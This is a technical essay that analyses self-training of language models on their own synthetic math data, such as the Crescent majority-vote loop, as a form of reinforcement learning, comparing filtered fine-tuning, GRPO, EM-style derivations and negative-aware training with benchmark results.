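# Self-improvement on synthetic data as reinforcement learning: what the comparison explains and what it hides

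## The self-training loop and the reinforcement learning terms needed to describe it

Self-improvement on synthetic data means training a large language model on text that the model itself wrote. The appeal is mostly economic, because expert-written questions with checked answers are slow and expensive to produce, whereas a model can generate questions and answers around the clock. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways a model can gather its own training data from most to least reliant on existing material. The ranking starts with filtering web text, followed by trial and error with tools and simulators, and then purely synthetic generation, in which the model uses nothing outside its own parameters.

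Reinforcement learning is a much older branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Similarly, a model that answers a question five times and trains on the answer most of its attempts agree on has tried five actions and become more likely to repeat the most common one. Some researchers build this procedure as reinforcement learning, with agreement as the score, while others build it as ordinary supervised training. If self-training is reinforcement learning under another name, what people know about rewards, and about how optimising a reward goes wrong, also applies to synthetic data, but if the two are only loosely alike, that knowledge may mislead.

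### Crescent, from prompt to trained model

In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Crescent, a loop with all the usual parts and little else. They used it to try to improve two of Meta's chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and the older Llama2-7B-Chat, at grade-school math word problems. For Llama3, the loop ran as follows.

It begins with a "bait prompt": "Generate a diverse math word problem requiring multi-step reasoning". Sampling from this prompt at a temperature of 0.95 yielded 75,000 candidate questions. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at a value near 1 the model's own probabilities are used almost unaltered.

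Many of those questions resemble each other. A small separate network, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each question into a vector, and the loop measures the straight-line (L2) distance between each new question and the earlier ones. When a distance is below 0.25, the loop gives the model both questions and asks it to modify the later one. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.25 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so the threshold catches near-paraphrases but not questions that only share a theme. In describing the method, Sun and colleagues say they rewrite duplicates, but in listing their settings they say they eliminate them. Rewriting seems the better reading, since 75,000 candidates led to 75,000 training pairs. Sun and colleagues also describe the loop as free of third-party models, which is true of the questions and answers but not of the embedding network.

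Next, the model answers every question five times, again at temperature 0.95, writing out its reasoning each time, and the loop keeps the most frequent answer. In Sun and colleagues' illustration, Tom has 20 dollars and wants apples at 3 dollars each. Two attempts give 6 apples and one gives 5, so the loop keeps 6. If answers tie for most frequent, the loop picks one of them at random. No step removes a question because its answers disagree, so a question that draws five different answers stays in the data, with one of the five picked at random as its label. Sun and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

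The last step is supervised fine-tuning for one epoch, a single pass over the 75,000 question–answer pairs. Each update changes the parameters to make the words of the kept answers more probable given their questions. With 128 pairs per update, one epoch takes about 586 updates.

A *self-training loop* is any procedure in which a model generates questions and answers, a rule selects among them, and the model trains on the selection. *Filtered fine-tuning* refers only to the final step, supervised training on the self-generated responses that pass the selection rule. Crescent runs this loop once. Yang and colleagues would not yet call this self-improvement, because they reserve that word for a process that repeats, with each round building on the output of the one before.

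### What Llama3 gained

Sun and colleagues tested the trained model on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contains only the question and an instruction, and the five-shot prompt adds five worked examples. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 34.5 to 63.3 per cent, while five-shot accuracy rose only from 75.8 to 77.6. The zero-shot gain was also much larger than the five-shot gain on two other sets of word problems (22.3 points versus 1.5 on ASDiv, and 25.5 versus 1.6 on a subset of GSM-Plus). Llama2 gained less on GSM8K (18.8 to 23.2 zero-shot, 23.0 to 25.1 five-shot), and its five-shot accuracy on ASDiv fell slightly.

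| Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K (per cent correct) | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 34.5 | 75.8 |
| Untrained, majority vote over several answers | 37.8 | 75.6 |
| Untrained, best prompt found | 45.1 | 75.7 |
| Crescent, 50,000 pairs, one epoch | 50.8 | 74.3 |
| Crescent, 50,000 pairs, four epochs | 62.6 | 75.9 |
| Crescent, 75,000 pairs, one epoch | 63.3 | 77.6 |
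| The same, with the best prompt found | 69.8 | 77.1 |

Formatting might explain the gap between the two columns. The marking program checks both the number after "####", the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions, and the last number in the output, and accepts the answer if either is right. A model that solves the problem and then adds a remark containing another number can still be marked wrong. The model is given five examples of the expected layout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, warns that formatting can reduce a score from 60 per cent to near zero.

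Sun and colleagues anticipated the objection. They collected the 453 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the original errors. It attributed 390 of them (86 per cent) to faulty reasoning, including 199 slips in working through the steps, such as losing track of a variable, and 98 calculation mistakes. The other 63 were answer-extraction failures. They also tried to match the gain by prompting alone. Their best attempt combined step-by-step instructions, careful wording about format and a majority vote, but it raised the untrained model's score only to 45.1.

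This answers the narrow objection that the training only taught the model where to put its answer, although the 390 include 20 errors that GPT-4o classified as "other". A wider objection remains, because most of the zero-shot gain looks like the model doing without examples what it could already do with them. An arithmetic error in a zero-shot answer doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model already scored 75.8, higher than the trained model ever scored without examples. The clearest evidence comes from the runs on 50,000 pairs, where after four epochs the zero-shot score had risen by 28 points but the five-shot score was the same as at the start. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a net gain of 28.8 points is about 380 questions. But 453 answers became correct, which implies that about 70 also went from right to wrong.

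The five-shot gain is the better measure of new ability, and it amounts to about 24 questions. Differences that small can be unreliable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem with the randomness turned off, and found that 9 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. GSM8K has more problems, and Llama3's five-shot scores also rose on the other two sets, so the improvement is probably real. A ceiling on GSM8K scores does not explain why it is small, since a specialised 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reached 88.2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

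### Which parts of the loop matter

Sun and colleagues removed parts of Crescent and measured Llama3's five-shot accuracy again. Accuracy was 73.0 per cent without the vote, 71.1 without the diversification step and 70.6 without either, all below the untrained model's score. Training Llama3 on its own unfiltered output therefore lowered its accuracy by about five points, while training with both filters raised it by a little under two.

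Adding the vote gained 4.6 points with diversified questions but only half a point with undiversified ones, which is odd if the vote drives the improvement. Difficulty may explain the gap. Sun and colleagues found that the undiversified questions were easier as well as more alike, and five attempts at an easy question tend to agree anyway, which leaves the vote little to correct. But they give only one figure for each variant, and training runs of this kind vary. When Xu and colleagues repeated one majority-vote method with three random seeds, the number of problems lost for each problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. The finding that all three cut-down versions did harm therefore deserves more weight than their ranking.

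Accuracy rose as the data grew from 25,000 to 75,000 pairs, then stayed level up to 150,000.

Another experiment in the paper, presented as evidence that Crescent is good for distillation (the transfer of skill from a stronger model to a weaker one), also serves as a control for self-training. Llama2 went from 23.0 to 25.1 per cent, with five examples in the prompt, after training on 50,000 pairs it had written itself. It reached 44.8 per cent when trained instead on 50,000 pairs that Llama3 had written under the same procedure. Llama2 could clearly learn far more than it did from its own samples.

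### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, or state. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the score is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Each action affects the next temperature. The set-up for language models is usually simpler, because the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Researchers call such one-step problems bandits, or contextual bandits when each choice comes with a context, which here is the prompt. The language model's policy is the distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which gives the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

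A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a numerical score for a response. Two rewards matter for self-training. The *gold reward* is 1 if the response's final answer matches a trusted reference answer and 0 otherwise. The *consensus reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the most frequent answer among the model's own samples and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, is the best-known method that trains on the consensus reward. It finds the most frequent answer among 64 sampled responses per question.

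Training aims to raise the expected reward, which for one question is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but a standard trick turns the derivative into an average over samples. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

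This is the *policy gradient*, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises expected reward. To estimate it, one samples responses, finds the direction that would make each one more probable, multiplies that direction by the response's reward, and averages the results. The derivation assumes that $r$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes. This holds for a gold reward but only approximately for a consensus reward, because a change in the model can change which answer wins.

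Estimates of this kind are noisy. Subtracting a *baseline* $b(x)$ from every reward reduces the noise. The baseline is a number, usually an average, that does not depend on the response. The expected gradient stays the same because probabilities sum to one, which makes the subtracted term average to zero. The difference $r(x,y)-b(x)$ estimates the *advantage*, or how much better a response did than the model's usual attempt. Suppose five answers about Tom's apples end in 6, 6, 6, 5 and 7. The consensus rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. With this mean as the baseline, each response ending in 6 has an advantage of 0.4 and the other two have −0.6. An update now makes the responses ending in 5 and 7 less probable, in addition to making those ending in 6 more probable.

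Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the current model and *off-policy* when they come from an earlier or different one. The formula above assumes on-policy samples. Lambert notes that engineers commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling again, and correct for the mismatch by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. Crescent draws all 375,000 answers from the starting model before training begins, so only the first of its roughly 586 updates is on-policy, and it applies no correction. Training Llama2 on Llama3's answers is off-policy throughout. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model. The two methods did about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current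 model did clearly better later, when it differed more from the starting model.

Drift can also do harm, because a model may earn more reward while getting worse at other things it did well. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy from before training. Training then maximises $J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the current model's responses. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert reports that many recent projects on reasoning leave the penalty out, and the training settings that Sun and colleagues list for Crescent don't include it either. Crescent's single short pass seems to have limited the drift enough, since Llama3's scores on five benchmarks outside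 mathematics moved by at most 1.6 points.

Most consensus-reward experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, where the group was 64 responses to each question. GRPO scores every response in the group, subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every word of that response. It clips the probability ratio, so that a response gains nothing further once the ratio has moved a set distance in the desired direction, and it normally adds the KL penalty to the training objective. In the apples example, the advantages become 0.82 for each response ending in 6 and −1.22 for each of the others. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces unusually large advantages on questions where nearly all responses score alike. If 63 of the 64 responses agree, each of them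 gets an advantage of about 0.13 and the remaining response gets about −7.9, whether or not it is right. If all 64 agree, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient apart from the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for the gold reward. Crescent, by contrast, includes a question with five identical answers in its training set at full weight, like any other.

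Papers in this literature often measure accuracy with *maj@k*, which counts a question as correct if the most frequent answer among $k$ samples is correct, or *pass@k*, which requires only one correct sample. If the true number of apples were 5, the five answers above would count as correct under pass@5 but not under maj@5. For a loop that trains on votes, maj@k on the training questions is the accuracy of its labels. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) measures this by checking the consensus of 16 samples against the true answers to a 2025 mathematics competition, while keeping those answers out of training. pass@k comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve at all. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised maj@k on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems but did not raise pass@k, even though its reward model had learned from answers checked for correctness.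 The training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve within $k$ samples.

### Where the loop came from, and the proposed translation

Crescent combines methods from earlier work. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a model trains on its own worked solutions that reach the known correct answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies STaR as "generate-then-filter". Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, replaced the known answer with a majority vote. According to *Semantic Voting* (2025), researchers had previously used majority voting only to pick a final answer when running a model. The questions still came from existing collections. In Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues, the model also writes the tasks, starting from a seed set. Crescent uses both majority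 voting and self-written questions, but without a seed set.

Sun and colleagues do not present the loop as reinforcement learning, which they mention only when describing an earlier system for writing code. They argue that the bait prompt keeps the questions relevant, the distance threshold keeps them diverse, and the majority answer is likely to be right because a hard problem has many routes to its one correct answer. They also argue that fine-tuning on the result reduces the variance of the model's answers across the domain. This last reason comes closest to describing a reward, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question has no variance and a perfect consensus score.

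The translation into reinforcement learning terms comes from other work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for TTRL: the prompt is the state, a sampled output is the action, the majority answer stands in for the correct one, and agreement with it is the reward. *DeepSeekMath* treats supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on filtered samples and GRPO as "either direct or simplified RL techniques" that differ in where the data comes from and how heavily each response is weighted. Filtered fine-tuning has been proved equivalent to a policy update under stated conditions. The row for questions is less settled, since some loops also train the question writer. Crescent fits each row with a qualification. For the third row, Xu and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning makes the responses that lose the vote less likely, whereas fine-tuning on the winners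 discards them.

| Part of the loop | Proposed counterpart | How Crescent differs from the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Context, or state | The model writes the questions; normally they come from a fixed dataset |
| Response | Action | The model gives five responses, and training uses one |
| Agreement with the majority answer | Reward | Losing responses drop out and incur no penalty |
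| Fine-tuning on the kept response | Policy update | About 586 updates, all on samples from the starting model |

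## Training on the kept answers as a policy update

Filtered fine-tuning and a policy-gradient step both raise the probability of responses that the model itself wrote. For the first update of a round they are the same calculation, apart from how much each question counts. The algebra is clearest with a fixed label, where the label is the final answer that the loop trains towards. (In Crescent the label comes from the model's own votes, so it can change as the model does.)

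### The gradient for one question

Take one question $x$ and one label, and let $C$ be the set of all responses that end in that label. The probability that a sampled response matches is $p=\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is simply $p$, and the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

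Suppose the loop draws $N$ responses to each question and fine-tunes on every one that matches. Supervised training on a response $y$ moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a response that doesn't match contributes nothing. On average, each draw contributes the sum above, so $N$ draws contribute $N\,\nabla_\theta p$. Since $N$ is the same for every question, it only rescales the learning rate. Fine-tuning on all the matching samples therefore follows the policy gradient for a 0/1 reward.

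Crescent keeps one matching response per question instead. A given matching response $y$ is the survivor with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/p$, so the average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in C\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p .$$

This step still holds even though a vote picked the label. The vote compares only final answers, so a response's reasoning does not affect whether it is chosen over other responses with the same answer.

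For a single question, the two rules' gradients point in the same direction. Across questions they differ, because the second rule multiplies each question's gradient by $1/p$. A question with $p=0.8$ gets a weight of 1.25 and one with $p=0.2$ gets a weight of 5, four times as much. Counting training pairs gives the same factor. With five samples per question, the first rule trains on about four responses to the easier question and one to the harder, while the second trains on one response to each.

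As $p$ approaches 1, both average gradients shrink to zero because the probability of the label can barely increase. Training on a kept response to such a question still changes the parameters. It makes that response's wording more likely and other wordings that reach the same answer less likely, and these changes cancel only over many draws. Crescent draws once per question, so the questions on which all five answers agree add mostly noise to its first update.

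Two of Crescent's settings make even the first update slightly inexact. Crescent samples at a temperature of 0.95, so the responses come from a marginally sharper distribution than the one it trains. It also uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size. GRPO runs commonly use AdamW too, so the optimiser doesn't separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning.

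### Which objective each algorithm climbs

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) extend this result to a family of algorithms. Each algorithm picks a question, samples $M$ responses, weights each response based on the rewards, and makes a weighted supervised update. Engineers usually justify their choice of weights as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht prove that the weights also determine what the training maximises, which is the average of some increasing function $h(p)$ over questions.

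REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm, has $h(p)=p$. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, the usual name for filtered fine-tuning against a gold answer, averages over the correct responses and has an $h$ close to $\log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, GRPO's $h$ is approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. This is exact only if GRPO uses the true mean and standard deviation instead of the sampled ones and omits the small constant that implementations add to the denominator.

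| Rule | Objective | Weight at p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every matching sample | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train on one matching sample | $\log p$ | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

With an outside label and few samples, the second row needs a correction, because some questions get no matching answer and drop out. The weight is then $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which is about 3.4 for $p=0.2$ and five samples. Crescent does not need this correction, since the winner of a vote always has at least one response behind it. In GRPO's row, the weight grows again as $p$ nears 1, and *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) proposes a different weighting partly to stop training from overemphasising questions the model has already solved.

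Researchers disagree about whether the choice of $h$ matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself. For a single question, maximizing any increasing function of $p$ is equivalent to maximizing $p$, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach $p=1$ on every question whichever function it was trained to maximize. They compare the dispute to the one over which of two standard loss functions to use in classification, where both give similar classifiers when data is plentiful.

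*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that $\log p$ is the right objective and ordinary reinforcement learning a rough approximation to it. The argument rests on the expansion

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{pass@}k .$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. Averaging over the successes among $N$ samples keeps the first $N$ terms, so extra samples improve both the objective and the estimate of its gradient. In code, this means dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. The method beat GRPO in every setting tested, and with a perfect checker it needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time.

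Davis and Recht's argument is about where training ends up if it runs to completion. A single pass over 75,000 questions stops far short of that, and until then the weights determine which questions the model learns from, so Davis and Recht's neutrality about the weights offers little guidance for Crescent. The experiments in favour of $\log p$ don't transfer directly either, because they used gold rewards. A low $p$ with a gold reward means the question is hard but its label is still right, whereas with a vote it means the model's answers barely agreed, and Crescent's rule gives the resulting labels the largest weight.

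If the model never produces the label, these algorithms have nothing to reinforce, whatever the choice of $h$. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the policy gradient solves this problem.

### A whole round as expectation-maximisation

The gradient identity covers one update, but Crescent makes about 586 updates on data from its starting model. A different argument, based on expectation-maximisation (EM), covers the whole round. EM is a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model as if that inference were correct. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses EM to derive ReST-EM, a loop that samples solutions to existing problems, keeps those that pass a check against gold answers or test cases, fine-tunes on them and repeats.

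Here the hidden part is the response that led to the label. For any distribution $q$ over matching responses, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p\;\ge\;\sum_{y\in C}q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y)} .$$

The expectation step chooses the $q$ that makes the inequality an equality for the current model. That $q$ is the model's distribution restricted to matching responses, $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)/p_{\text{old}}$. Generating responses and discarding those that don't match gives samples from it. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the right-hand side. This means raising the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the kept responses, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

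The two sides are equal at the start of the round, so any increase in the right-hand side raises $\log p$ by at least as much. This guarantee holds for any number of gradient steps in the round, so it fits Crescent better than the one-step identity does. But it applies to the average over the training questions, so individual questions can still get worse. It also assumes that training improves the fit to the whole distribution $q$, while Crescent has only one sample from $q$ per question.

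Singh and colleagues' objective weights each response by its reward but, unlike their derivation, does not divide by $p_{\text{old}}$. This makes no difference for a single question, but over many questions it turns the objective back from $\log p$ into $p$, and easy problems dominate the data because they yield more correct solutions. To reduce the imbalance, Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem on the MATH competition set, the cap starts to bind when $p$ is around 0.3. Above that level, each problem contributes about ten solutions, as under the $\log p$ rule. Below it, problems contribute in proportion to $p$. Crescent keeps one response per question, which is equivalent to a cap of one.

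These methods descend from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber published in 2017. Their program combined its current policy with a tree search that looked ahead through possible moves, so it played better than the policy alone. It then trained the policy to imitate the stronger play and repeated the process. ReST-EM replaces the search with plain sampling and a filter. Singh and colleagues also describe Huang and colleagues' majority vote as a search procedure inside the expectation step. That description fits Crescent equally well. The vote over five answers serves as the expert, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

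But imitating the vote can't fully explain Crescent's zero-shot result. After training, Llama3's single answers on GSM8K were right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for the untrained model's votes.

### Stale samples within a round

After the first update, the model that Crescent trains is no longer the model that generated the data. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log p$ is an average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the matching responses, weighted by how often the *current* model produces each one. Crescent averages the same terms but weights them by how often the *starting* model produces each response. The two averages diverge when training changes the relative probabilities of the matching responses, but an increase in $p$ alone does not make them diverge.

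Suppose the starting model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and after some training it uses the first method 80 per cent of the time. Fresh samples would reflect that preference and could entrench it. The stale data from the starting model is still evenly split, so it pulls the model back towards using both methods equally. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues more generally that training without negative examples keeps a policy close to the model that supplied the samples, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

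Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the drift as a bound that loosens. They write the expected reward as an average over the starting model's samples, each multiplied by the ratio $u=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$,

$$p\;\ge\;\sum_{y\in C}\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\text{constant},$$

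and the right-hand side is the objective of supervised training on all the matching samples. The two sides are equal at the start and move apart as the model changes. If training doubles the probability of every matching response, taking $p$ from 0.5 to 1, the bound rises only to about 0.85.

Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, weights each kept response by the ratio of its probability under a slightly older copy of the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. As the copy gets closer to the current model, the bound tightens and the update approaches a true policy gradient. For long responses the ratio is a product of hundreds of factors and can become extreme, so they clip and smooth it.

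They illustrate the benefit with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so two-thirds of its successful pulls are on the right. A model fine-tuned on the successes copies that ratio and gets an average reward of 5/6, whereas the weighted version learns to pull only the right lever. The example depends on the reward varying for the same action. A fixed label removes that variation, because a response either ends in the label or doesn't. Filtered fine-tuning carried to its limit would then put all the probability on matching responses. A vote over five samples restores some of the variation, since the same response can be in the majority in one draw but not in another.

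Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 curated reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised the score from plain fine-tuning's 56.7 per cent to 66.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 60.6 to 64.1, and on a MATH subset it barely moved (94.4 to 94.8). This evidence is thin, because the AIME gain is three problems out of 30, and the plainly fine-tuned model already reached 63.6 on GPQA when Muennighoff and colleagues, who had assembled the traces, forced it to reason for longer. A different model had written the traces, and Qin and Springenberg used the starting model as a stand-in for it when computing the ratios. A self-training loop would be a cleaner test, because the starting model would have written the data. Reweighting can also be unreliable. Zhu, Su and colleagues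 (2026) note in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that a related method, which weights the training by the probability of each token, helps in some areas of reasoning but is unstable on other tasks.

Drawing fresh samples is the more direct fix, and Singh and colleagues measured how much it adds. When they ran a single round of ReST-EM with three times the usual number of solutions per problem, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 40.3 per cent on MATH. When they drew fresh samples for each round instead, it scored 41 per cent after the second round and 41.9 per cent after the third.

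Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger effect. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting puzzles with a single whole-number answer, comparing GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on the same 73 prompts and with the same answer checker. GRPO reached 77.8 per cent on held-out puzzles and filtered fine-tuning reached 66.9. Filtered fine-tuning with new samples in each of three rounds reached 70.1, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO drew new samples 300 times, so three rounds probably understate the benefit of fresh sampling.

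Staleness should affect Crescent less than it affected filtered fine-tuning in Chaudhry's experiment, because Crescent trains on each of its 75,000 questions once, while Chaudhry's model trained for several epochs on responses to the same few dozen prompts. Still, Llama3's large zero-shot gain means that by the end of training the model differed considerably from the one that wrote the answers.

### The discarded responses

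Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the kept responses, but because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of those responses lowers that of the rest. Discarding the rejected responses doesn't change the expected first update. Training with a baseline, which does push rejected responses down, has the same expected gradient and less noise. Any harm from discarding them must therefore come from the extra noise or from later updates.

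After resampling, Chaudhry still found a gap of 7.7 points. It could come from the absence of losing responses or from the weighting of questions, and his design does not separate the two effects. He kept every correct sample, so the data followed the $p$ rule. In a set where a third of the prompts were hard, only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples came from the hard ones. On the hard test puzzles, the untrained model scored 29.0 per cent, the filtered versions between 23.3 and 29.7, and the GRPO versions between 40.7 and 58.0. The quality of the tuning is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because he tried nine configurations of filtered fine-tuning on each set of prompts and only one recipe for GRPO.

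Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of wrong responses by splitting the reinforcement learning signal in two and training Qwen models on each half. Reinforcing only correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$, because the responses became less varied. Penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k over the whole range up to $k=256$, and often matched or beat GRPO. ReST-EM also trained only on correct solutions, but it raised PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every $k$ tested. Capping the solutions at ten per problem and restarting each round from the base model may have helped.

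The most direct test puts the losers back into supervised training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, call their method negative-aware fine-tuning. It starts from the observation that the sampling model is a mixture of two distributions, one over its correct responses and one over its wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^{+}+(1-p)\,\pi^{-}.$$

Training aims to make the model $\pi_\theta$ match $\pi^+$. Substituting $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^+$ in the mixture and rearranging gives an implied model of the wrong responses, $\pi^-_\theta=(\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi_\theta)/(1-p)$. NFT fits $\pi_\theta$ to the correct responses and $\pi^-_\theta$ to the wrong ones, both by ordinary maximum likelihood.

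Suppose $p=0.6$ and the old model gave some wrong response a probability of 0.1. If the new model also gives it 0.1, the response's implied probability among wrong responses is $(0.1-0.06)/0.4=0.1$. If the new model gives it zero, the implied probability is 0.25. To fit the wrong responses well, the new model therefore has to stop producing them.

With unlimited data and capacity, training on the wrong responses alone would lead to $\pi^+$, the same target as filtered fine-tuning. The discarded responses thus provide more evidence about that target. Chen and colleagues also prove that NFT's gradient is identical to GRPO's when every update uses fresh samples and each question is suitably weighted.

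They compared the methods on two Qwen models, using gold answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems and drawing fresh samples at every iteration. DAPO, shown in the table, is a refinement of GRPO.

| Average over six mathematics benchmarks (per cent) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
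| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Restoring the wrong responses added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. Filtered fine-tuning alone had delivered about 80 per cent of the total gain for both models, and on the smaller one it finished only 1.2 points behind GRPO. That gap is much smaller than Chaudhry's, possibly because Chen and colleagues sampled afresh throughout and had far more questions. On this evidence, the policy-update description fits filtered fine-tuning best when the data is fresh and plentiful. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a repeated form of supervised fine-tuning that uses both correct and wrong samples performs comparably to GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

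NFT also provides a test of the question weights. If NFT's loss weights every question equally, the expected gradient is $\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, the mirror image of Crescent's rule, so a question with $p=0.8$ gets a weight of 5 and one with $p=0.2$ gets 1.25. Chen and colleagues found that this did worse than two alternatives, which correspond to gradient ascent on $p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ and performed about equally well. Davis and Recht's indifference therefore looks reasonable for that pair but not for a rule that favours easy questions.

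Rewarding a correct response has a natural stopping point, because its probability can't exceed 1. Penalizing a wrong response can lower the logarithm of its probability without limit, and on stale samples nothing restrains this fall. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that negative examples can then wreck a model. Chen and colleagues also cap the penalty, because they found that very heavy penalties lowered accuracy. Crescent can make 586 updates on old data without any correction partly because it has no negative examples.

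All these experiments used gold rewards, so the responses they penalised were wrong. When a vote determines the reward instead, a losing answer is sometimes correct, and discarding it does less damage than lowering its probability.

### One action per response

The derivations all treat the problem as a contextual bandit, with a whole response as one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces this idea to interactive machine translation, where systems that learned from user feedback treated a whole translated sentence as a single action. *RL in Name Only?* argues that treating each word as a separate action adds little, because the state is just the text so far, each added word determines the next state, and the final reward is spread evenly over all the words. The problem is then still a bandit, and training reduces to supervised learning on the model's own outputs, filtered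 by outcome.

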